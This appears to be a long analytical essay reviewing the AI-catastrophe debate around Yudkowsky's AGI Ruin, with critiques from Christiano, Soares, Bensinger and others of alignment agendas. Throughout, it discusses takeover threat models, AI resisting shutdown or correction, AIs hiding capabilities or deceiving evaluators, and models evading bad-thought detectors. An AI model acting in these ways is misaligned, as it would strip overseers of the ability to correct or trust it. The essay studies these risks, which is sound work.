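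One reader tested the rule in the comments by arguing that people should accept unethical strategies for even a tiny gain in the odds of survival. The reader suggested using propaganda to coordinate a halt to the supply of computer chips and the shunning of researchers who make AI more capable. When Yudkowsky asked how likely this was to work, the reader admitted that the odds were low and said the aim was to buy time for some lucky development. Yudkowsky replied that the plan was therefore to do the bad thing and almost certainly die anyway, while harming the reputation of people who were preparing to use any luck that came.

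A commenter in the same discussion suspected that people sometimes cite unintended consequences to hide their discomfort about breaking a rule. They may keep looking for bad effects until they find enough, and then stop. That is a fair warning, but it also applies to someone who wants to break the rule and stops looking once he has found enough good effects.

### Whether the framing helps people carry on

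A reader called AI_WAIFU objected that making dignity the goal is emotionally the same as giving up. If humanity survived, this reader did not want to look back on having aimed for anything less than survival, and doubted that anyone would fight as hard for dignity as for a wonderful future. This and the other most popular objections had little to do with measuring dignity in bits.

Bensinger liked both the post and this reply. He thought they guard against opposite mistakes, since people who refuse to consider defeat may lose touch with reality and people who dwell on it may lose the will to work. He recommended trying each attitude and keeping whichever works, and he would not have recommended Yudkowsky's attitude to everyone doing good work on long-term risks. Another reader defended Yudkowsky with the example of someone who decides to build a time machine because it would be immensely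 valuable. The reader argued that if the evidence turns against the project, it is healthier to admit this and work on something achievable than to keep making plans that depend on time travel.

Jeffrey Ladish proposed a different slogan in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is an event that would let a losing player win, such as drawing a particular card. A player who is far behind should stop trying to limit the damage and plan for one of those events, even an unlikely one. Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity is probably doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. He thought his strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's and that only the mindset differed. He did not find the association with "dying with dignity" inspiring, as the first results of his web search for the phrase were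 about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives.

Several readers objected that people facing AI, unlike card players, cannot work out what their outs are. One wanted everyone who adopted the slogan to imagine somebody repeatedly screaming at them that they do not know all their outs. A person who mistakes a bad plan for the only hope may ruin better chances that he never noticed. It is also much easier to devise a plan that does great damage than one that solves alignment, so the slogan could do harm overall even if it misled only a few people. Ladish called the concern legitimate but thought that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. That example is not very reassuring, because the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

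Another reader defended "dignity" as a practical test. When every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at 0%, people can't compare plans by which is likelier to prevent death, but they may still be able to tell which is more dignified. This could work well for choices such as whether to lie to a donor. It seems less useful for choosing between two honest research projects, because people probably can't judge by dignity which would add more bits to the log odds of survival.

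Ladish admitted that he knew of no outs and was working on things that an out might require. In that situation, playing to one's outs mostly means looking for them, which is close to what Yudkowsky recommends. The choice between the slogans then depends on how people react to them. A leading alignment researcher had told Ladish that hearing Yudkowsky constantly say every plan will fail had damaged their motivation. In the comments on the original post, one reader said it had made them decide to work on alignment, and another said they intended to go drinking. These reports show that both reactions occur, but not which is more common, since only some readers leave comments. Ladish was very confident that Yudkowsky's framing was bad for him personally, but much less sure that his own framing would suit people in general.

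Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, rejected the pessimism that makes it seem necessary to aim for dignity instead of survival. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he argued that humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on the problem hardly grow in size or influence. He uses "dignity" to mean a competent and serious effort, rather than the log odds of survival measured in bits, so he can consistently hope for survival without it. If he is right, the probability of survival is not close to zero, and people can aim for it without being certain of disappointment.

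Other critics worried about how outsiders would react. One reader had a brother who regarded Yudkowsky as an alarmist, thought the community around him seemed like a cult, and so never looked at its arguments. Others replied that without Yudkowsky, far fewer people would take the danger seriously. In the post, Yudkowsky answers that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people and it had not worked. He also expected that if humanity survived, it would be partly because people had talked openly about the danger.

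At least one newcomer misunderstood the post. This person, who recognised Yudkowsky's name from his earlier writing, asked why everyone on the site agreed that AI would inevitably destroy humanity. Several readers explained that they did not agree, and Bensinger said that "no hope" was an overstatement. Months later, the newcomer returned and called the site a cult, or at least something very like one.

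One critic also complained that Yudkowsky had announced an extreme conclusion without giving his reasons. Bensinger replied that people who give a high probability of ruin should not have to meet a higher standard than those who give a low one. The critic agreed, but said the missing explanation had confused people. Some readers had already seen a private draft in which Yudkowsky listed his arguments, and one of them considered it far more informative than the post. Yudkowsky published the list two months later as *AGI Ruin*.

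## The central argument: alignment must work on the first dangerous attempt

*AGI Ruin* has 43 numbered points, and Yudkowsky calls it a poorly organised list of rants. He had tried several times to write something tidier but failed, because each reader had a different reason for thinking humanity could survive AGI and wanted that reason addressed first. The points still form a single argument.

Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He thinks the problem is solvable, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, because the ideas that work reliably tend to be simple once found. His example comes from neural networks. For decades most of them used a fragile function called a sigmoid, which passed training signals through many layers very badly. Its replacement,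 the ReLU, simply outputs its input or zero, whichever is larger, and works much better. Yudkowsky expects people to build the first dangerous AI with alignment methods as fragile as the sigmoid.

### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky assumes that his readers already accept two background ideas. Orthogonality is the idea that a mind of any intelligence can have almost any goal, so an AI does not become kind by becoming clever. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals call for the same means, such as resources and control, so an AI with no concern for people would have reasons to get them out of the way. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

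1. A misaligned superintelligence would defeat humanity.
2. Some AI will be the first that could kill everyone if misaligned, and nobody can correct a failure at that point.
3. People must therefore learn to make AI safe by working on systems too weak to be dangerous, and the safety must carry over to dangerous ones.
4. An AI's capability carries over to new situations further than its alignment does.
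5. No use of AI that is weak enough to be safe would stop other people from building a dangerous one.

He concludes that humanity is not on course to have an aligned AI when it needs one, and that everyone will die.

The first critical try is the first time anyone runs an AI that could kill everyone if misaligned. An AI is that dangerous when it could, with or without its makers' permission, gain the means to overpower people or build something else capable of doing so. Yudkowsky writes that having only one chance is where "practically all of the real lethality comes from". He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed. He also thinks they face a deadline, because humanity can't simply decide not to build AGI. In his view, either the single chance or the deadline alone would be a terrible threat by historical standards.

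Developers need to learn from weak systems because of how they train AI. They cannot let an AI kill its operators and then correct it, so they have to train it where mistakes are harmless. It would also be too expensive to let an AI fail a thousand times at an enormous real-world engineering project, whereas a program can lose a million games of Go at little expense. The AI therefore has to behave well in circumstances very unlike those of its training.

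Yudkowsky expects capability to survive this change better than alignment because contact with the world corrects false beliefs but not goals. If an AI has a mistaken belief about chemistry, its predictions fail and training removes the mistake. If it has come to value high ratings from people instead of their welfare, training can't correct this as long as both goals produce the same behaviour, because they earn the same scores. He also thinks that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which training tends to find because it helps with so many tasks, and that alignment has no such core. His main evidence is human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception.

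The last premise is about what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, a large action, done with the help of an early AGI, that stops anyone else from building a misaligned one. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run AI. He doesn't recommend this, but offers it as a slight overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would take. Developers could always build something weaker and safer, but he argues that this wouldn't stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

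### How later versions changed it

In April 2023 Bensinger tried to give the basics without most of the technical detail. His essay, MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, lists ten reasons and then reduces the core concern to a message short enough for Twitter. The message contains four claims:

- AI that can do science and engineering will probably become vastly better at them than people.
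- That would give it a decisive advantage.
- People are not on track to know how to aim such an AI at the goals they intend.
- An AI with unintended goals would tend to seek control of all resources as a means to them.

The short version leaves out the first critical try and the pivotal act. In the longer list, Bensinger also gives a different source for the danger, the difficulty of the task itself. He asks readers to imagine a plan picked at random from all the plans that would achieve a superhuman technological feat, such as a fast computer simulation of a human brain. He thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because plans that succeed at something so hard usually involve gathering resources and removing threats. On this view, an AI would not need self-awareness to be lethal.

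In February 2025, MIRI published *The Problem* on its site for readers who had never heard of orthogonality. In it, MIRI argues that a powerful AI would pursue goals, which Yudkowsky had largely taken for granted. MIRI's reasoning is that an AI can finish a long task only if it keeps returning to its target despite surprises and obstacles, as the chess program Stockfish keeps playing to win. Such an AI would treat an attempt to switch it off or change its goal as another obstacle. MIRI discusses the first critical try only briefly, as one of several reasons to expect that a superintelligence will have the wrong goals.

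In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that September, Yudkowsky and Soares again make the single chance central to their argument. They describe a gap between the time before an AI can kill everyone, when people can still change it, and the time after, when it must not try because it would succeed. They compare crossing that gap to building space probes, running nuclear reactors and securing computers, all tasks at which competent engineers have failed.

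MIRI has also moved away from the pivotal act. The later copy of *AGI Ruin* on MIRI's site calls it a "pivotal use" and adds an introduction explaining the two background ideas. *The Problem* has no pivotal act and instead asks governments for a worldwide halt.

The subject of the argument has also shifted, from the first AGI powerful enough to be dangerous in *AGI Ruin* to superintelligence in *The Problem* and the book. It is easier to believe that a superintelligence would defeat humanity than that the first dangerous AGI would. But focusing on superintelligence leaves open what happens with the weaker systems that come first, and the best objections are about those systems.

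### Whether a rogue AI would win

MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people. In one week they would do almost 200 years of thinking. MIRI admits that this would not produce 200 years of new technology, because experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. It expects a superintelligence to work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run simulations so that they need few real tests.

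*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) is the most detailed early reply to *AGI Ruin*. Christiano agrees that people would have very little chance of controlling their future if a server farm somewhere were running incredibly powerful unaligned AIs, but he finds it very unlikely that the world will reach that point in one step. He argues that before any AI can defeat humanity with technology that nobody else has, slightly weaker AIs will either have killed people by more ordinary means or have greatly advanced human research. In the second case, humanity would be far better equipped to face the first superintelligence than it is today.

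Christiano also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities while it waited for an opportunity, because developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, which selects against any AI that holds back. A commenter under his post concluded that, in stories of sudden defeat, either a less powerful AI than the one described would turn on people first, or people would already have managed to align AIs up to that level. Both possibilities are less frightening than the original story.

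MIRI's essay *The Problem* also overstates how fast AI overtakes people. It claims that AI vastly outperforms any human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. A LessWrong commenter objected that this had been false for chess, Go, mathematics, essay writing and programming, unless "very soon" can mean several years. Someone who defended the essay's basic point conceded that the passage was hyperbolic.

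Several years might still be too short, though. Christiano expects little time between weak and very strong AI, and thinks AI could easily go from doing a tiny minority of the world's intellectual work to doing a large majority within a few years. Bensinger points out that even in Christiano's gradual scenarios, superintelligence follows fairly soon after AI that matches human scientists. Bensinger adds that any one of several advantages, such as speed, mathematical ability or the option of adding more hardware, could be enough to take AI well past human scientists. AI would stay at their level long enough for society to adapt only if none of these advantages made much difference.

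The premise that alignment must work on the first dangerous attempt is strong for a superintelligence and much weaker for the first AI that attempts a takeover. A failed attempt would give people a warning. Yudkowsky expects a capable AI to prevent such warnings by holding back until it is confident of winning, but an AI just below the dangerous level might misjudge its chances. *The Problem* describes something similar on a small scale. In a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, researchers gave an AI secret instructions during training, and it made incompetent calculations about when to lie to its evaluators. MIRI worries that people will see how clumsy such behaviour is and conclude that it is harmless, but ignoring a warning is a different problem from not getting one.

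### What people can learn before the critical try

Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But he says Yudkowsky often conflates this with the much stronger claim that people cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Yudkowsky grants in *AGI Ruin*, though, that developers can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. He and Christiano disagree about how much of that information will still apply to a dangerous system.

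Yudkowsky's argument starts with the possibility that a sufficiently capable AI might behave well in training to mislead its developers. Nobody knows whether such deception would appear early or late among the alignment problems of a superintelligence, so he guesses about halfway. Roughly half of the problems would then appear only after AIs had begun to deceive. Developers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory, but this would help only if they foresaw all of them, succeeded in producing them, and found solutions that still worked on far more capable AIs.

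Christiano thinks this hardly changes the overall chance of success. He reasons that people will die regardless of the other problems if they fail to solve deception, and can go on to study those problems if they solve it.

This is a good reply for most problems, but it doesn't cover a problem that arises only in dangerous systems. An AI has no real chance to overthrow its makers until it is powerful enough to do so. MIRI compares earlier tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power. Developers could stage a false opportunity, but they would learn little if the AI realised it was a test, and a more capable AI is more likely to realise it. Yudkowsky also expects that training an AI not to take staged opportunities would produce only superficial fixes, which would fail in a superintelligence with very different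 thoughts.

A lot therefore depends on how far the first dangerous AI differs from the last harmless one. Yudkowsky expects fast gains in capability, which may break many safeguards at about the same time. Christiano thinks this is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argues that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a big leap from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. In the magazine *Asterisk* in 2025, Clara Collier similarly objected that the book's case for a single chance depends on a sudden leap in ability, and that Yudkowsky and Soares do too little to show that one will happen.

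Gradual progress would not remove the critical try. Even if AI improved only slightly each week, there would be a first week in which a takeover could succeed. But that week's AI would closely resemble the previous week's, so most of what people had learned would probably still apply. The disagreement is partly about what happens next. A reader of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) suggested that progress could be gradual and predictable until AI can do research by itself, and then jump to superintelligence. On this view, the hard part is stopping at a system that can do research alone but is not yet much more competent than people. Anyone who hopes to use such systems for defence would need to stop there.

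Gradual progress would also produce many dangerous attempts instead of one, because every stronger AI after the first dangerous one has to be safe as well. Suppose, for illustration, that people build ten such AIs and each independently has a 99% chance of being safe. The chance that all ten are safe is about 90%, but it falls to about 35% if each AI has only a 90% chance. Christiano expects AI to speed up alignment research as well as AI development, so later attempts might be safer. Even so, people who rely on gradual progress need very reliable methods by the time AI becomes dangerous.

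Christiano thinks much of the danger comes from institutions. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before it is too late. A commenter was more hopeful because some products may depend on alignment. For example, a company cannot sell an AI that runs the electricity grid if the AI keeps doing unsafe things.

### Whether capability carries over further than alignment

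Christiano also accepts part of this premise. He thinks an AI will learn an accurate model of the world more robustly than a general habit of being nice. Even if it were trained on what a person would do when trying to be nice, he expects it would eventually imitate whatever process actually produced the data rather than become nice. He considers many of Yudkowsky's points about how AI behaves outside its training roughly right, but too sloppy to support a conclusion several steps away.

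The premise is also only a comparison, so alignment could carry over less far than capability and still carry over far enough. For example, an AI might stay safe well past the point where it could kill everyone, and become dangerous only when it was far more capable. People could use it in the meantime to find better alignment methods. Yudkowsky needs the stronger claim that alignment fails by the time an AI is able to kill everyone.

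Yudkowsky expects an early failure because powerful reasoning works against corrigibility, which is an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. An AI with almost any goal is less likely to achieve that goal if it is switched off. As he puts it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". He compares training an AI to accept shutdown with teaching it arithmetic and then insisting that 222 plus 222 makes 555. The AI may learn to give this answer in training, but the exception conflicts with everything else it has learned, so it will very likely break on new problems.

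The comparison fits an AI that wants something else and has been taught obedience as an exception better than it fits an AI whose main goal is to accept correction. The second kind of AI would make no error in reasoning by letting somebody switch it off, and Yudkowsky himself says that reality does not determine goals the way it determines the answers to sums. The difficulty is giving an AI that goal reliably. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to cause the shutdown. Christiano treats this failure as weak evidence of the problem's difficulty, because he thinks MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve.

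Bensinger's argument about random plans has a similar gap. Developers do not pick plans at random, even if perhaps most plans for a superhuman feat are lethal. They train AI on human writing and reward answers that people like. Bensinger replies that an AI can model people without resembling them, just as a weather program need not be a cloud. He thinks present methods will produce something more like a random plan than like the work of a civilisation of human geniuses, though he admits that neither describes current AI well. His reply shows that training on human writing may not produce a humanlike mind, but it gives much less support to the claim that the result will be close to random in the respects that matter.

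Criticising the book in 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that imperfect alignment need not be catastrophic, much as titotal had argued in reply to Soares. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* restates the usual reasons for thinking that it would be. Most goals give an AI an incentive to control everything, and an AI with values only similar to ours might create a future of almost no value. A harmful goal can also be useful for a while. For example, an AI told only to maximise a company's revenue might make the company richer before it gained enough influence to harm society.

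But a future of almost no value could still contain survivors, and by Yudkowsky's own standard people would then have solved alignment. MIRI argues that an AI with the wrong goals would leave no survivors, because people use resources it could put to other purposes and might build a rival superintelligence. MIRI also denies that an AI would keep people alive to trade with them. People stopped using horses for work once cars did it better, and after that the horses' survival depended on how much anyone cared about them. This is a good reason to doubt that trade would protect humanity, but it doesn't rule out an AI that cares about people slightly, and such an AI might leave some of them alive if that took very few resources.

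### Pivotal acts and the deadline

Christiano thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided, because aligned AIs could make the world safer in many smaller ways, none of which has to be decisive by itself. For example, they could do alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, or use up the opportunities that a misaligned AI would need to grow explosively.

Yudkowsky challenges others to name a way that an AI weak enough to be safe could still stop the next developer. If people could work out how to do this themselves, he argues, they would not need to wait for AI. If they could not, the AI would need abilities they lack, so they could not rely on its weakness to make it safe. They also could not fully check its plan, because the plan would depend on facts about the world that they did not know.

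Christiano answers that in almost every field of research and development, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. He is right about mathematical proofs, which may take years to find but only a few days to check. An alignment method is harder to check, because the failure that matters most may not appear until the critical try. Still, people don't have to check everything for AI to help. A system that finds mistakes in alignment proposals would be useful even if it missed some.

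Yudkowsky also argues that training on safe tasks cannot prepare an AI for a pivotal act. One commenter took this as a dilemma in which the AI either remains too weak for the job or acquires general intelligence along the way and kills everyone when someone uses it. Christiano instead expects developers to train the first AIs that transform the world on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine their work in large projects, with many people involved at first. This would avoid the dilemma if no single AI in the project needed dangerous abilities, but it would fail if the project as a whole behaved like one powerful agent pursuing a goal.

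There is also a political objection. A laboratory that could impose a limit on powerful computers could impose anything else it liked, and Christiano expects governments to regard it as a threat to their existence. He admits that persuading governments to adopt such a limit would be an unusual political success, but he gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives survival.

The deadline requires only modest assumptions about people. *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (Bensinger, 2023) gives the example that if fifty random large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one would. Even if each company had only a 5% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would is about 92%. Christiano hopes that the world would by then have better alignment methods and stronger defences, so that one reckless company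 could not destroy it on its own.

### From "likely" to "almost certain"

Somebody could accept most of the argument in a moderate form and conclude only that ruin is likely if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. To conclude that ruin is almost certain, they would have to accept stronger versions of most of the premises:

| Premise | Version that supports "likely" | Version that "almost certain" needs |
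|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence would defeat humanity | It would usually win | It would almost always win, even if earlier AIs had strengthened people's defences |
| There is a first critical try | Nobody can correct a failure at that point | The same |
| Safety must carry over from weak systems | Lessons from weak systems often miss something important | They almost always miss something fatal |
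| Capability carries over further than alignment | Alignment is the more fragile of the two | Alignment almost always fails by the time an AI can kill everyone |
| No weak, safe use of AI removes the deadline | Not needed for the conditional claim | Needed only for a forecast that ruin is coming |

A simple calculation shows how much stronger these versions are. If a superintelligence built with present methods has an 80% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned one has an 80% chance of winning, the chance of ruin is 64%, ignoring other routes to it. For the chance of ruin to reach 95%, the two chances, if equal, would each have to be about 97.5%.

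Like Yudkowsky, Bensinger compares alignment with computer security, and he adds that secure software lags far behind insecure software. This is good evidence that a new and poorly understood AI will go wrong on its first critical try, which supports the moderate version. But programs fail in many ways, and the comparison doesn't show that almost every failure of a superintelligence would kill everyone.

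Yudkowsky has another reason for an extreme estimate. In *AGI Ruin*, he claims that practically all the difficulty lies in getting from certain death to any real chance of survivors. He thinks anyone who got that far could probably bring the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort. If so, middling risks are rare, and his estimate depends mainly on whether he expects people to find a workable method in time. But this claim fits poorly with the rest of his argument. When a method works half the time, engineers usually make it reliable by watching it fail, and he says nobody will be able to do this with a dangerous AI.

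*The Problem* reports that MIRI's research leadership would put the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term. Unlike the figures Yudkowsky and Soares have given individually, this estimate is explicitly conditional. It can be right only if neither a year's delay nor a lucky discovery is likely to save humanity.

The title of Kraus's (2025) review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, suits the moderate version better. An argument that depends on unsettled questions can justify great alarm, but it allows a greater chance of survival than "almost certainly" does.

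Bensinger says uncertainty about how society will respond is one of the largest reasons he still has any hope. An even larger one may be that nobody knows exactly how hard alignment is. Past failures cannot rule out that somebody will think of a brilliant new approach tomorrow. He still bets strongly against it, because he sees so many obstacles and so many attempts have failed. Christiano draws a weaker conclusion from the same record. He thinks society has put very little effort into alignment so far, and that people mostly do not yet know how hard it is.

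## Why each research agenda was expected to fail

Yudkowsky and Soares have also judged most of the leading research agendas one by one. Yudkowsky gave many of his verdicts in a September 2021 online chat with mostly anonymous researchers, which MIRI published that November, and he revisited several of these verdicts in *AGI Ruin*. In July 2022 Soares discussed more than a dozen proposals in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He wrote most of it as imaginary conversations with the people behind the proposals, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of their ideas. Several of those people replied in the comments.

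Soares asked whether each proposal would survive what he calls the sharp left turn, when an AI's abilities suddenly begin to carry over to many new fields but its alignment does not. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he adds that working out how to aim an AGI at all looks harder to him than deciding where to aim it.

Soares's simplest example is an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define, and this AI would not have to obey anybody, but Soares thinks people have basically no idea how to build even this. Developers could train an AI to make diamonds in many settings, but he expects it to switch to some other goal once it became much more capable. One commenter disagreed, arguing that diamond is such a natural concept that ordinary training would probably get it right, though they thought human values were much more fragile.

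### Shared goals or acceptance of correction

Developers can try to build an AI that wants exactly what people want, or one that has imperfect goals but lets people correct it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls both approaches unworkable, for different reasons.

People could safely leave an AI unsupervised if it shared their goals. Yudkowsky calls the right goal coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He thinks this goal is far too strange and complicated to teach an AI on the first try, even by training the AI to work it out for itself.

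An AI that accepts correction could start with a much simpler goal, because people could fix its mistakes. Soares agrees that this approach is plausibly a lot easier, but Yudkowsky expects a capable AI to resist correction. He also warns that people can hide the difficulty from themselves if they confuse this approach with giving an AI good values. For example, someone who hears that human values are too complicated to teach may answer that the AI only has to accept correction. When told why the AI would resist, the same person may answer that an AI with good values wouldn't.

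Giving an AI roughly decent goals and also making it correctable might still work better than doing either alone. The AI would have less reason to resist correction, and correction could then improve its goals. Soares discusses a version of this idea, in which an AI can see that people would object to being killed without a subtle understanding of ethics. He accepts that some goals are easier to instill than others, but says researchers still wouldn't know how to instill them, or how to check what the AI is pursuing after a sharp left turn.

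In its own research on corrigibility, MIRI looked for a formula that would make an AI accept a shutdown button. Suppose an AI expects to score 10 points by finishing its work, and its designers give it *s* points for shutting down when someone presses the button. If *s* is less than 10, the AI gains by stopping people from pressing the button, and if *s* is more than 10, it gains by getting them to press it. Designers could make the two scores equal, but the AI would then have no reason to keep the button working. In the 2021 discussion on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky praised the researcher Stuart Armstrong for helping to state this problem precisely, and said that as far as he knew, every attempt to solve it had failed.

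Christiano, who considers MIRI's failure weak evidence, doubts that people need a formula. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he compares training an AI to breeding animals. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and readiness to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans carefully ran the breeding programme, he thinks it might break down only far beyond current human abilities. Breeding is a better comparison than natural selection because AI developers, like breeders, choose what they reward. But an AI might only pretend to be friendly during training, which is not a concern when breeding dogs.

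### Training on human feedback

Developers commonly show people a model's answers, ask which are better, and train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. Yudkowsky objects that people make systematic errors. If raters regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a model that learns their preferences perfectly will be confidently wrong. Developers also can't tell from a high rating whether an answer was good or only fooled the rater.

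Christiano accepts much of this. He thinks there is probably no reward that people would be happy for an arbitrarily clever AI to pursue as hard as it could. He is most hopeful about rewards that become more intelligent along with the AI.

Soares does not think better ratings would be enough. He describes a conversation with Vivek Hebbar, who suggested that if developers had a perfect measure of how good an action is, every step of training would make an AI both slightly more capable and slightly better, so they could continue until it was very capable and very good. Soares answers that an AI will gain many of its abilities outside training, much as people get many of theirs from culture and textbooks instead of their genes. Those gains would come without any matching correction to its goals.

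Like Yudkowsky, Soares relies heavily on the comparison with human evolution. One commenter under his post thought this was the wrong comparison. Evolution shaped people's ability to learn and what they find rewarding, and each person then formed values during life. The commenter therefore compared training an AI to the link between one person's rewards and that person's values, which looked much tighter. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs would probably not wipe them out after becoming enormously powerful. The commenter gave this parallel about 66% of the weight in thinking about the problem, and evolution about 4%.

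This is a good reason to rely less on evolution, which has produced human intelligence only once. It is less reassuring about alignment, because parents and teachers influence children's values but don't reliably instill the ones they intend.

The researcher Rohin Shah replied to Soares that his plan was to give an AI's overseers as much power as possible to detect problems in what it does and how it reasons. He agreed that this does little about a sharp left turn, but he thinks such a turn is unlikely, so he works on the situations he does expect. Richard Ngo, whom Soares had put in the same imaginary conversation, tentatively gave Soares's view a 20% chance of being right. Both were worried about AI but thought Soares was much too confident about how it would go wrong.

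Soares makes the same objection to two related proposals. Owen Cotton-Barratt and others suggested training AIs to be truthful, so people could ask whether the AIs were plotting anything. Soares points out that truth is a much harder target than diamond, since it involves what the AI told its operators and what they took it to mean. A main author of the paper's alignment appendix replied that the group had never offered truthfulness as a plan for solving the central problem. They expected truthfulness to run into many of the same difficulties, so research on one would help with the other.

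Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman want an AI's goals to adjust when it learns to see the world in more detail, an approach they call concept extrapolation. In their toy test, a program learns to sort pictures of faces in which the expression always matches a word written on the picture. It is then shown a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. The program should detect that its training fits two goals, one about faces and one about words, and keep both as candidates. Soares thought it worthwhile to have an AI ask people about such cases but saw little connection to directing an AGI. Armstrong replied that the asking was a minor part, and that the main aim is to ensure the candidates include at least one goal humanity could survive, and then to select it.

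### Extending human oversight

People can't reliably rate work they don't understand. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* identifies this as the main unsolved problem for superhuman AI, but treats it as a solvable machine-learning problem that researchers can study as models improve.

Christiano's proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, is to strengthen the supervisors along with the AI. A person, H, works on a question with many copies of a weak assistant, A₀, each handling a small part. The team is slow, but it can do more than the person alone. Developers then train a faster assistant, A₁, to imitate the team, and the person starts again with copies of A₁. In general,

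Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).

If each new assistant is as trustworthy as the team it imitates, the AIs become more capable without ever getting far ahead of their supervisors.

In a critique that MIRI published in 2018, Yudkowsky complained that this scheme left too many details open. Christiano could often answer part of an objection, but in ways that Yudkowsky thought would make other difficulties worse. Yudkowsky could not see any single set of choices that would make the whole scheme work. In replies that MIRI printed alongside the critique, Christiano called the difficulties legitimate but said that Yudkowsky had misdescribed his current views.

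In the MIRI discussion three years later, Yudkowsky added that the fast copies would not be faithful to the slow teams, because gradient descent is imperfect. Small errors could add up. If each round of copying had a 99% chance of introducing no serious flaw, the chance of getting through 50 rounds without one would be about 60%. But this assumes that nobody repairs a flaw, and a stronger team might find mistakes that a weaker one missed.

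Yudkowsky also thinks the approach is too slow. One participant in the discussion proposed designing advanced technology by steps that people already know how to check, and using AI only to automate those steps. Yudkowsky compared this to strapping mechanical aids to a horse instead of building a car. He expected the slow method to still be about 50 years of ordinary research away from success when someone with stolen code and a less careful method ended the world.

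Christiano replies that Yudkowsky tends to attack one way of carrying out an idea and then give up on the idea, although future researchers can choose whatever details work. This is a fair answer to the claim that a whole approach is hopeless, but it does little to show that any particular version will succeed, and nobody should count on a scheme with this many open questions. Yudkowsky does rate Christiano above nearly everyone else in the field. He said in 2021 that Christiano's fundamental ideas were all wrong, but that hardly anyone else was trying to have fundamental ideas, and that with ten more people like Christiano, "something might go right".

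### Eliciting what a model knows

Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), works on a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Suppose an AI manages a dam and learns to predict what the security cameras will show. It may know that the dam has cracked even when the cameras show nothing wrong. ARC wants to train an extra part, called a reporter, that tells people what the AI knows. Developers could then notice bad behaviour early and train against it.

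Soares expects the reporter to fail at the sharp left turn. The AI's new abilities may not come from gradient descent, so developers may have no quick way to correct them through training. Its concepts may also change too fast for the reporter to follow. He compares this to someone who scans animals' brains throughout evolution and learns to read their vision very well, but is baffled when one species invents language and abstract mathematics. A reporter that did keep up would have to be extremely capable itself, and people would need some other way to keep it honest.

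Christiano replied that ARC already considers abilities that arise outside training, such as an AI searching for plans internally, deliberately improving its own ways of thinking, or adopting new algorithms that bring their own dangers. He considered some of these real problems but didn't think any ruled out ELK. If an AI was aligned before it gained such abilities, he expected it to try to stay aligned as it learned to think in new ways, much as future people will face alignment problems of their own and try to solve them. He also rejected the picture of a reporter decoding an alien mind from outside, because developers would update the reporter at every small step as the AI changed.

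Christiano's main complaint was that Soares's sharp left turn was too vague to test. ARC's method is to describe an AI's reasoning in detail, look for a case in which the reporter would mislead people, and try to fix it. He wanted Soares to describe such a case. The researcher John Wentworth objected that finding an accurate concrete version of the problem might itself be the hard part. Christiano answered that he wanted clear examples, not necessarily formal definitions. He compared himself to a cryptographer who finds one kind of attack on a system and works on stopping it, without claiming that this will make the system secure. Wentworth basically accepted this.

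Christiano's method can make steady progress on any failure somebody can describe. But Soares worries about failures nobody has thought of, so his inability to give an example counts only a little against him. Christiano didn't claim to have a solution either, and said existing strategies fail in more basic ways than the one Soares describes.

### Reading networks and proving limits

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal numbers to work out what it is computing. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that Chris Olah, a leading figure in this work, would get "far too little done far too late", though he considered Olah exceptional for trying something that mattered. In *AGI Ruin* he adds that discovering a murderous plan inside one AI doesn't tell people how to build another without such a plan, and that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts may also produce bad thoughts that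 are harder to detect.

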